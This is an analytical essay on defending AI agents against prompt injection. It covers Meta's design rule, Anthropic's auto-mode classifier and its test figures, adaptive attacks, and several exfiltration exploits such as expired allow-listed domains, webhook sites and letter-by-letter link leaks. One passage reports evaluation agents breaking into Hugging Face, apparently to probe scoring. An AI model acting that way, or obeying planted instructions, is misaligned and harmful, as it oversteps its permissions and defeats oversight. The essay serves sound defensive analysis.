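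The classifier is itself a language model. Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Code's auto mode uses two-layer defense with Sonnet 4.6 classifier* summarises an earlier version, which saw the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent couldn't argue it into approving something. It didn't see the tool results either, so instructions planted there couldn't reach it directly. An attacker could still reach it indirectly by influencing the wording of the agent's commands.

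Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public or private, and it should now block a leak like the one in the GitHub exploit. Anthropic says the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. But the check still depends on a model recognising when an action does this, so it isn't deterministic.

Under Meta's exception for supervision, an agent in auto mode can have all three properties and still comply with the rule if the monitor is reliable.

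### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its models in 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. The testers ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex with a similar automatic reviewer.

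With the safeguards off, the Claude models let through an average of 0.09% of attacks. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. That left the monitor almost nothing to stop, so the test is much better evidence about the models than about the monitor. OpenAI's reviewer had more attacks to stop, since 19.03% of those on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without it.

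A better measure of the classifier comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that Apollo designed the attacks to expose failures, so the miss rate on real traffic should differ. The classifier also missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a study that compared it with 1,053 human reviewers.

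The failure rates of the two layers can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. In that case, if 0.09% of attacks get past the model and the monitor misses 7% of attacks, about 6 in 100,000 succeed. But an attack that looks like a normal part of the user's task may get past both layers, much as one message could get past both halves of the divided invoice agent.

With no successes in 720 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%, if every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success is then (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%. A higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests.

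But the attempts weren't independent. Ten runs of one scenario use the same task and attack, so a model that resists the first will probably resist the others. In the extreme case where all ten runs always agree, the test contains only 72 separate results, and the upper bound rises to about 4%.

Figures for an older model suggest that this effect can be large. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have had a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), but the measured figure was 63%. Further attempts on the same target therefore added much less than they would have if they were independent.

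Both bounds also depend on the 72 scenarios being representative of the attacks people will face. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, whereas a serious attacker would optimise them against Opus 5 with auto mode switched on. That difference probably matters, because Gray Swan, which also runs competitions in attacking agents, found that attacks that broke weaker models "barely transferred upward" to stronger ones. The 720 attempts give no bound for attacks designed later against this particular system.

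### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The evidence on such attacks comes from the test Willison used to support his rule, which covered 12 published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that developers had tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against automated attackers that were too weak and knew nothing about the defence.

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested four kinds of defence: special wording in the prompt, extra training, filters, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. For each defence, they chose an attack method that makes an attempt, scores the result and revises the attempt. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The adapted attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

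Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported that 2% of the fixed attacks in a benchmark succeeded against it, but when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the model, 96% succeeded. On a selection of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

All the models in these tests were released before 2026, so the 96% figure is not an estimate for Opus 5. The attackers also had a lot of computing power, and some received a filter's confidence score after each attempt, which someone planting text on a web page normally wouldn't get. Two of the 12 defences dealt with attacks by the model's own users.

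The paper also gives a reason to expect newer models to do better. In earlier work on image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, but training gave real protection when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI appears to be moving toward this approach. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), it gave its Atlas browser an adversarially trained model after its own testers found a new class of attacks. OpenAI also said that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon.

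Anthropic knows this objection well, since Nicholas Carlini contributed to its article on auto mode. It still published a test that used attacks tuned on a different model.

### Results for the models of 2026

Models have become much harder to hijack within a year. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a browser 1.4% of the time, even with improved safeguards. In July 2026, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

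The table adds results from other settings. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card, the technical report released with a new model. Schneier (2026) quotes results from the newer Gray Swan benchmark, a different benchmark from the one used for Opus 4.5, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* includes OpenAI's own figure.

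| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% at the first attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 16.5% within 15 attempts | Schneier |
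| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |

The two rows for Opus 4.6 show that a single test result is a poor measure of a model's overall security. An attacker with enough attempts could usually hijack the model through a graphical interface, even though the coding result alone would suggest that the problem was solved. Opus 5 does far better than its competitors on Gray Swan's benchmark, but attackers could still make use of a 2% success rate within 15 attempts.

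OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it calls "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also offers Lockdown Mode for people at higher risk. Willison points out that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

Google's models have done less well in outside tests. The Decoder's article on Opus 4.5 gives attack success rates of up to 92% for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Vaughan (2026) summarises a later test, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and used attacks that misrepresented where data came from. When the data was formatted as a web page, between 33% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Training a model to refuse a stranger's orders may not help much here, because the model mistakes the data for genuine data from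 a legitimate source.

### Willison's reply and Rehberger's attack

Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another. He wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem, but he wanted more independent confirmation first. He also described an attack and said he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it. A software package comes with instructions to download files with a helper program before running the tests, but the helper is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. Programmers run setup commands like this every day, and the command itself doesn't reveal what the helper will do.

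Singh, Yang and Chen had published a related test the month before. Their IssueTrojanBench (described in Vaughan, 2026) gives coding agents malicious GitHub issues, some of which ask the agent to install a disguised package. In 4,176 runs against Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard. This is far worse than the browser test results, perhaps because an agent that has to resolve an issue has good reason to do what the issue says. The researchers also found that the main protection was the model's own refusal rather than the software around it, which fits the small difference that auto mode made in the Trajectory Labs test.

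On 26 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic's article, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack began with a request to summarise a web page, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The agent downloaded an archive and ran code that looked harmless but loaded a malicious file from that archive. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that three versions of the attack succeeded in three, three and four out of five runs. These samples are too small to estimate the success rate well, since three successes in five are compatible with anything from about 15% to 95%. But they are enough to show that the zero from the commissioned test doesn't carry over to attacks designed for the system.

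Willison (2026) reports that in a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode's classifier, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command.

One reader objected that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack". The distinction matters for Anthropic's claim about prompt injection, but much less for the design rules, because the agent still processed untrusted input and the attacker's program still ran wherever the agent's commands could run. Rehberger recommends a sandbox with no private files and restricted network access, which would have limited the damage.

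Anthropic's formal position is more modest than its engineers' remarks. According to Rehberger, the company treated his report as information rather than a flaw to fix, because it considers auto mode a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic also wrote in its August article that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, similarly describes defence against prompt injection as ongoing work and points companies that deploy agents to deterministic controls such as sandboxes.

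Direct comparisons of deterministic enforcement and detection are still rare. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty (2026) tested defences outside the model against adaptive attackers. The result was consistent with enforcement being harder to beat than detection, but didn't establish that it is.

### What would meet Meta's condition

Meta's rule applies until developers can "reliably" detect and refuse prompt injection. "Reliably" needs a numerical threshold, which depends on how many people an attacker can reach. Suppose someone emails the same attack to a million users of a mail assistant. A success rate of 0.4%, the most favourable bound from the 720 attempts, would allow up to 4,000 thefts. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would mean about ten thefts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would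 need about 300,000 independent attempts without a success.

A larger test of the same kind would still cover only the attacks in it. Nasr and colleagues describe a more suitable standard from computer security, where experts call a defence robust if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, can't reliably get past it. To test agents this way, skilled outsiders would attack the actual combination of model and monitor for months, with full knowledge of how it works and a large reward for success. The defence would have to withstand attacks through email, browsers and graphical interfaces as well as code, and somebody would have to repeat the test for each new model.

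Anthropic has already done some of this. According to VentureBeat, it tested Opus 4.8 in four settings with an attacker that adapts to the model's behaviour, then paid people to attack the model live for a week. If a longer, independently run contest produced no successful attacks, that would be a serious argument for retiring the rule for that one system, but not for every agent. Meta's own Muse Spark is far from qualifying, since attacks on it succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

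Rehberger's attack shows that a model could detect and refuse every planted instruction, as Meta requires, and still run a stranger's malicious program because the program looked like an ordinary part of the job. Before Meta gives such an agent all three properties without supervision, it would also need evidence that untrusted content can't cause serious harm in other ways.

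## Whether two of the three properties are safe enough

Meta's rule lets an agent with only two of the three properties run without supervision. The diagram in Meta's post originally labelled each overlap between two properties "safe". Willison objected two days later, in an update to a post that otherwise recommended the rule as the best practical advice available for building secure agents.

### Untrusted input and the power to act

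Willison objected to the combination of A and C. He wrote that an agent that reads a stranger's text and can change something may do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He saw no easy fix, because an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, even one that holds no private data. He said an agent without B can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" for its user's security. His example was an agent in a tight sandbox, cut off from the company's live systems.

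Meta still changed the label to "lower risk". One of the post's authors accepted the criticism of "safe" and said that the rule sets a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection. A commenter on Willison's post suggested labelling the pairs "danger" and the centre "OMG stop", but added that even these labels would not reflect what a particular business has to protect.

Ayzenberg's reply fits Meta's original wording, which lists sensitive systems and production settings under B. It also covers an example from Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta*, in which an insurer's agent reads claim documents and can issue payouts. An attacker files a claim with hidden instructions to approve it and pay €4,800 into an account they choose. No data leaks, so the lethal trifecta doesn't cover the attack. But the payment system matters to the insurer, so on Ayzenberg's reading the agent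 has all three properties and needs supervision.

A drawback of this reading is that B and C are no longer separate questions for harmful actions. An agent that can change an important system has access to it (B) and can change state (C), so only A is left to check. For these actions, Meta's rule therefore amounts to a stricter one, under which an agent that reads untrusted input may not change anything important without supervision. Checking all three properties separately matters only for leaks, where an agent may have access to private data but no way to send it out, or a way to send data out but no access to private data.

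Andrew Bullen, head of AI security at the payments company Stripe, proposes this two-part rule. ai-era's *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)* (2026) summarises a talk in which he called untrusted content plus a sensitive action the "lethal bifecta". He argued that Stripe can't keep untrusted content away from its agents, so people have to review the sensitive actions. Bullen admitted that a lot depends on what counts as "sensitive". As a rule of thumb, he includes any change to a production system, any message and any broad communication. Stripe's developers label each tool with facts such as whether it changes production systems, and software uses the labels to decide when a person must review a call.

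The following examples show how much depends on the meaning of B:

| What an agent that reads untrusted input can do | B, if it means only private data | B, if it means any system that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pay insurance claims | No | Yes |
| Issue discount coupons for a shop | No | Yes |
| Change test data in an isolated sandbox | No | No |
| Fill in forms on any website, without logged-in accounts | No | Not for the user, but perhaps for the site's owner |

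Most changes that people would pay an agent to make resemble the first two rows. Ayzenberg's reply therefore answers Willison's objection, but largely by moving the useful cases out of the AC pair. It also makes the rule harder to apply, because a developer has to judge which systems matter instead of just reading a list of tools.

Some harm remains even on the broad reading. Meta's web research assistant is an AC agent that can send requests to any address, so an attacker who hijacks it could post spam or submit false complaints. Ayzenberg's definition doesn't cover these harms to other people because it considers only the security of the agent's user. Meta writes that a prompt injection against the AC version of Email-Bot would have "no meaningful impact", which is plausible for a bot in a test environment but not for every AC agent.

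An attacker can also run up the owner's bill by making the agent waste tokens. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, treats such attacks as the old problem of denial of service, on a system with no resource limits. A spending cap would contain the damage.

### Untrusted input and private data

An agent with A and B can't act, so an attacker has to get the user to act instead. Suppose an assistant that can only display plain text summarises an email about a supplier's new bank account. The attacker has hidden an instruction in the email to add to the summary that the accounts department has confirmed the change. The user reads this and pays the attacker, even though the agent followed Meta's rule throughout.

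*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, lists scams and phishing through Google's document assistant among the known outcomes. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) uses a test set of 48 injections. Ten mostly distort content, for example by favouring natural remedies or removing political material. Another ten lower code quality, for example by skipping PayPal payment verification or ignoring SQL injection during code review. An agent that only drafts code could still cause harm in this way if a programmer trusts the draft and publishes it.

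Access to private data can make the deception more convincing, so B adds to the danger of A even when the agent can't send anything out. An assistant that can search the inbox could mention the supplier's real order number and the exact amount due, which a stranger writing directly to the user wouldn't know.

Meta treats misinformation in an answer as less serious, and there is a case for this. The attacker could send the same lie straight to the user, as phishers already do. Each theft also requires the user to act, and the user can open the original email. But a summary may leave out the odd sender address or clumsy wording that would have made the user suspicious, and people may trust their own assistant more than a stranger.

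How much this matters depends on whether the user can check the answer. Someone who asks for a summary of a newsletter risks little, but a doctor using an application like the one Kearns tested may have no time to reread a long patient record. Developers should require an independent check in such cases, even though Meta's rule doesn't.

### Private data and the power to act

An agent with B and C can read secrets and change production systems without anyone's approval. Its protection against prompt injection depends entirely on keeping untrusted text out, and developers can easily misjudge which text is untrusted.

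Employees may think of a customer database as internal even though a public form on the company's website writes to it. In the online discussion of Meta's rule, one participant asked whether data in such a database counts as trusted. Another replied that anything an attacker might be able to fill in, including through a form, is untrusted. The Salesforce AgentForce flaw of September 2025 could be exploited through a form of this kind.

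A database can also become untrusted after a developer has approved the agent that reads it. If the marketing department later adds a public form that writes to the database, the agent gains property A even though its own code and permissions haven't changed. The developer therefore has to keep track of who can write to each source, directly or through another system.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives more detail about the attack on the coding agent Cursor through a Jira ticket. The ticket could make Cursor leak secrets from the code repository and the developer's Amazon cloud credentials from the same computer. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off confirmation for the Jira tools or let Cursor run with few confirmation prompts.

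Meta's rule could lead a developer to choose those settings. If the developer trusts the company's tickets, the agent appears to have only B and C and to need no supervision. One mistake about A then lets the attack in and removes the human check that might have stopped it. The paper recommends limiting the agent to the repositories or directories it is working on. This would have kept the cloud credentials out of reach even if the developer had misjudged the tickets.

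Users make the same kind of mistake when they install an add-on, because they are likely to regard its instructions as trusted. OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on developers' machines, can use "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that other people write. According to *ASTELD* (2026), the company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on the ClawHub marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Later reports raised the total to 1,184 as the investigation widened.

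One commenter on Willison's post suggested treating the model itself as untrusted input, because nobody knows everything in its training data. Every agent would then have property A, so Meta's rule would require supervision for any agent that also had B and C. The concern is reasonable, but a definition that gives every agent property A doesn't help a developer decide which text to keep out of an agent's input.

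### Harm carried from one session to the next

Two sessions can each appear to follow Meta's rule and still allow an attack, because a note saved in the first can carry a planted instruction into the second. If the developer doesn't count the note as untrusted input, a second session that opens the user's private calendar and sends invitations seems to have only properties B and C.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested such an attack on Claude Code and OpenClaw. The attacker can publish a document but can't question the agent or see its output. The user gives the document to the agent and asks a harmless quiz question about it. The document contains a request, worded as if it came from the user, to remember a rule for later. One rule was to invite a certain address to every new calendar event. The researchers then started a new session and asked for an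 ordinary calendar event.

The 360 documents combined 30 questions with four malicious rules and three formats. Claude Code stored the rule in 66.9% of trials and leaked data in 81.7% of the later sessions. For OpenClaw the figures were 73.7% and 55.5%. The later sessions probably all began with the rule already in memory, since Claude Code's second rate is higher than its first. If so, the whole attack would succeed about 55% of the time against Claude Code (0.669 × 0.817) and 41% against OpenClaw (0.737 × 0.555).

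The experiment used DeepSeek and Qwen models in a simulated workspace, so the attack may succeed at different rates on Claude Code with one of Anthropic's own models. Still, the results show that testing a single session can be misleading. Claude Code running on Qwen3-Max leaked data in only 6.4% of first sessions but in 70% of later ones. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, likewise warns that scanning a single turn can miss attacks that activate later.

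Huang and colleagues also added a reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's explicit confirmation, and to ask before acting on a stored rule in a way that might disclose information. In the calendar tests, the reminder reduced how often the agents stored a rule from an image or PDF to below 7%. When the rule was in plain text, Claude Code still stored it 84% of the time and OpenClaw 67%. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder hardly helped, and both agents still leaked data in about 97% of trials.

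An attack can also spread through files not usually considered memory, such as the cache that Cline's issue-sorting job shared with its release job. Cline (2026) explains that an attacker who could run code in the sorting job could fill the cache beyond 10 GB, which makes GitHub delete older entries. The attacker could then add replacements with the names the nightly release job expected.

The incident could have done more harm. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), Cline said that the unwanted program wasn't malicious and that the company found no evidence of exposed user data.

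In June 2026, Ariel Fogel spoke of attacks that need only two properties. He may have had cases like Cline's sorting agent in mind, though Infosecurity Magazine's report of his talk doesn't name the research he meant. The agent fits his description because it had A and C but, as Willison (2026) notes, no access to important secrets. The case is weaker evidence against Meta's rule as Ayzenberg explains it, because a job that can alter files used in a release isn't isolated from production.

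Fogel's company, Pillar Security, published another case two months after his talk. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how an attacker could use one agent to attack another in the repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. The company calls this the first practical case in a production system and says it could have compromised software that many teams use.

To prevent such attacks, a developer has to adopt the cautious reading of A, under which a session has A if it loads anything written by an earlier session that had A. Suppose an agent browses the web on Monday and saves a note. On Tuesday it reads only the note and files a ticket. On Wednesday a coding agent with access to production reads only the ticket. Tuesday's session inherits A from the note, and Wednesday's session inherits it from the ticket, although neither session browsed the web.

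A new session therefore gives protection only if the system guarantees several things:

- It records where each saved item came from, and ordinary code keeps this record where the agent can't change it.
- It covers every place where information survives. *Agents of Chaos* lists memory, document collections, installed skills, software dependencies, MCP servers and browser sessions.
- Copies and summaries of an untrusted item remain untrusted until a person has checked them or code has reduced them to a form too narrow to carry an instruction.

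Taint tracking can provide much of this if its labels persist after a session ends. *Ring-0 by Default* describes memory poisoning as tampering with a store that doesn't protect the integrity or origin of its contents, and points out that operating systems have had defences against such tampering for decades.

These guarantees would restrict an assistant with one permanent memory. Once it saves a note after reading a stranger's email, every later session that loads the memory has A. A developer could instead give the assistant two memories. Only the user and sessions without A could write to the first. Any session could write to the second, but the agent could load it only when it lacked B or C. But an agent with access to private data and the power to act then couldn't use what it had learned from email or the web.

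### Harm without an attacker

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no planted text had hijacked them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Neither design rule was written for this, because both address outsiders who gain control through something the agent reads. An agent that reads nothing untrusted doesn't have the lethal trifecta, and Meta's rule lets it have B and C without supervision. But access and the ability to act are all an agent needs to pursue a harmful course by itself, and filtering its input wouldn't prevent this. Sandboxes and narrow permissions could limit the damage if the agent can't break out of them.

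## Whether a capability can really be removed or supervised

Both design rules depend on developers being able to remove a capability from an agent. Meta's rule also relies on a person or program to reliably supervise an agent that keeps all three properties. Developers most often try to remove external communication, but researchers keep finding routes for data to leave that vendors had meant to close, as they did with EchoLeak.

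### Five channels that stayed open

Salesforce's Agentforce answers employees' questions about their company's customers. An employee's browser could load images only from domains on Salesforce's allow-list, but one of those domains had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and received customer data there. According to The Hacker News (2025), the domain was available for as little as $5. The entry was presumably correct when it was added, but became dangerous when the registration lapsed.

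Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates the main fix to 8 September. Salesforce recovered the domain and began checking the links its agents produce against a list of trusted addresses. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reported new leaks from Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Capsule Security found them, and both companies issued patches. The attacks came in through public forms, but the entry doesn't describe how the data left, so Salesforce's list of trusted addresses may not have failed.

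Google's code editor Antigravity has an agent that can use a browser, which opens sites on an allow-list without asking the user. Google's default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, text hidden in an online programming guide makes the agent collect code and cloud credentials and send them to a webhook.site address.

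A second restriction failed in the same demonstration. A setting blocked Antigravity's file-reading tool from opening the file containing the credentials, but it did not apply to terminal commands, and the agent used one to print the file.

Google had warned users about data theft when they first opened the program, and Willison (2025) notes that it listed the problem among "known issues" it was working to fix. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* describes a later setting that lets a company block every site it hasn't listed, but only for the browser agent. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger had also reported data leaving through a tool that reads web addresses and through the display of images, so a company still has to deal with those routes separately.

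By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, could send web traffic only to certain domains. One of them belonged to Anthropic's API, which outside programs use to access its models and store files. Willison reported in January 2026 that PromptArmor had planted instructions containing a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to that account through the permitted domain, and the attacker could then retrieve them.

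Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval. Although the user is entitled to see the data, these messages could leak it to an attacker. A message could contain images from outside websites, and opening it triggered requests to those sites. A request could carry a OneDrive download link that works without a login, letting the attacker fetch the whole file. Meta's AB version of Email-Bot would permit such a message, since the user is surely on the list of trusted recipients. Willison, who described the Copilot flaw in May 2026, mentions no fix for it or for the one in Claude Cowork.

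Anthropic had a stricter control on the web fetch tool in its ordinary Claude chat, which remembers facts about the user from earlier conversations. The tool was supposed to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or Anthropic's search tool had returned, so the model couldn't add private data to an address. In September 2025 Willison tested the tool and concluded that an attacker couldn't use it to steal data.

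Ayush Paul found a gap in July 2026. The tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site whose links led from letter to letter and induced the model to spell out details about the user by following them. The model never wrote an address of its own, but each choice among 26 letters gave the site's owner about 4.7 bits of information (log₂ 26), and ten choices are enough for a ten-letter name. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the gap itself, and it closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

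### What the controls failed to check

An agent has lost the ability to communicate externally only if nothing an attacker can observe depends on the private data. That is hard to verify, so the vendors checked something easier.

| Product | What the control checked | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentforce | The image's domain was on a list | Who owned the domain now |
| Antigravity | The site was on a list | Who could read what the site received |
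| Claude Cowork | The domain was on a list | Whose account received the files |
| Copilot Cowork | The message went to the user | What opening the message would request |
| Claude's web fetch tool | The model hadn't written the address | What the choice of address revealed |

Domains that many customers share are especially hard to restrict, because a company may have good reason to allow them. In January 2026 the email program Superhuman leaked data, a problem it has since fixed, because it loaded images from docs.google.com. Willison explains that this domain also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in a web request. Yet Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the instructions for a newer agent that removes links by default, uses docs.google.com as an example of an address to trust. This doesn't show that Coworker has the same flaw, since an administrator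 may be able to block images from a domain while allowing links to it. PromptArmor recommends blocking images this way in Salesforce's settings and avoiding broad entries that include sites where strangers can post.

A tool's name can be misleading too. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that the search tool used by the agent in Notion, a workplace program, accepted a full web address as a query. Someone checking the agent's tools might have counted search as a way to read, but it could also send a client list to an attacker's server. Willison suggested making the tool reject web addresses.

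The web fetch flaw is also relevant to Meta's hypothetical travel assistant, which may request only unmodified URLs returned by a trusted source. How well this restriction works depends on which sources count as trusted. If the assistant accepts links from a hotel's website, whoever controls that website can offer a hundred different links and learn something from which one the assistant opens.

These five attacks are consistent with Willison's advice to remove a capability, because each vendor had left the channel partly open. An agent with no network connection, whose output appears only as plain text, would have withstood all of them. Like Willison's list of exploits, these cases can't show how often such controls work. A developer who claims that an agent lacks property C because of an allow-list should be able to say who can read the data sent to each destination on the list.

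### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI took a more drastic approach with Lockdown Mode, which disables many of ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations, and in June the company began extending it to personal accounts. The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the restrictions:

| Feature | What remains in Lockdown Mode |
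|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be old or missing |
| Images | No images from the web, and perhaps none in ordinary answers; users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research and agent mode | Nothing; both are off |
| Code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | The code can run but can't use the network |
| Files | ChatGPT can analyse files the user uploads but can't download any |
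| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | Whatever the administrator allows |

An attack like Paul's would fail if ChatGPT read copies of pages that OpenAI already holds, because no request would reach the attacker's website to reveal which links the model chose. In Meta's terms, a personal account in Lockdown Mode can still process untrusted input (A) and access private data (B), but it loses most of its ability to change state or communicate externally (C).

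It can still read a malicious file and give a wrong answer, as OpenAI acknowledges. The mode doesn't change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing, or network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer who turns on internet access in Codex sees an "Elevated Risk" label and can limit access to a list of permitted domains, but still has the difficulty of choosing which domains to trust.

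A user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. The switch is in the program's interface, so an attacker would have to use planted text to persuade the user to press it, for instance by claiming that an answer is incomplete without live browsing. This is much better than letting the agent change its own settings, but the protection still depends partly on the user's judgment.

Managed workspaces carry more risk because administrators can leave apps connected. OpenAI advises administrators not to let even a trusted app make changes unless they can confirm that a malicious actor couldn't see the result. This advice addresses the error behind the five failures. Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository, so opening one would fail OpenAI's test even if the administrator trusts GitHub. A comment in a private repository might pass. The administrator has to judge each action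 separately, which takes more work than approving GitHub once.

OpenAI originally aimed Lockdown Mode at "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams, and said most people didn't need it. Most people also have a reason to decline it, because it turns off many of the features that make ChatGPT an agent. In this mode, ChatGPT can't help someone compare today's flight prices or fill in a form, though a lawyer who only wants a confidential contract summarised loses little by using it.

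The two OpenAI documents describe how the mode works but give no results from attacks on it. OpenAI acknowledges that data could still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Connected apps would be a good place for outside testers to start, because an administrator's mistake there can reopen a channel for data to escape.

### What 1,053 testers approved

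Lockdown Mode doesn't help an assistant that answers customers or changes code. Such an agent may need all three properties, in which case it also needs supervision, usually by a person who approves each action. Antigravity protects its allow-list with the same kind of approval. According to Google's *Allowlist / Denylist*, when the agent tries to open an unlisted site, the user sees an "always allow" button that permanently adds the site with one click.

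Anthropic tested this kind of approval before it made auto mode, its automatic monitor, the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so no dangerous command ran.

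The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the remaining numbers follow:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table suggests that having a person review whatever the monitor allows would add little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. If their errors had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6% of 116). Some commands were probably harder for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous.

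The comparison is also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the study, and a monitor that blocked everything would score 100%. At Gusto, a payroll company that is an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal, but that figure doesn't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

The testers had little reason to be careful. They lost nothing by approving a command that deleted files in somebody else's test environment, while a developer working on her own project could lose a week's work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more attentive than usual, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas an attacker would choose commands that look routine, and both the testers and the monitor would probably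 have caught fewer of those.

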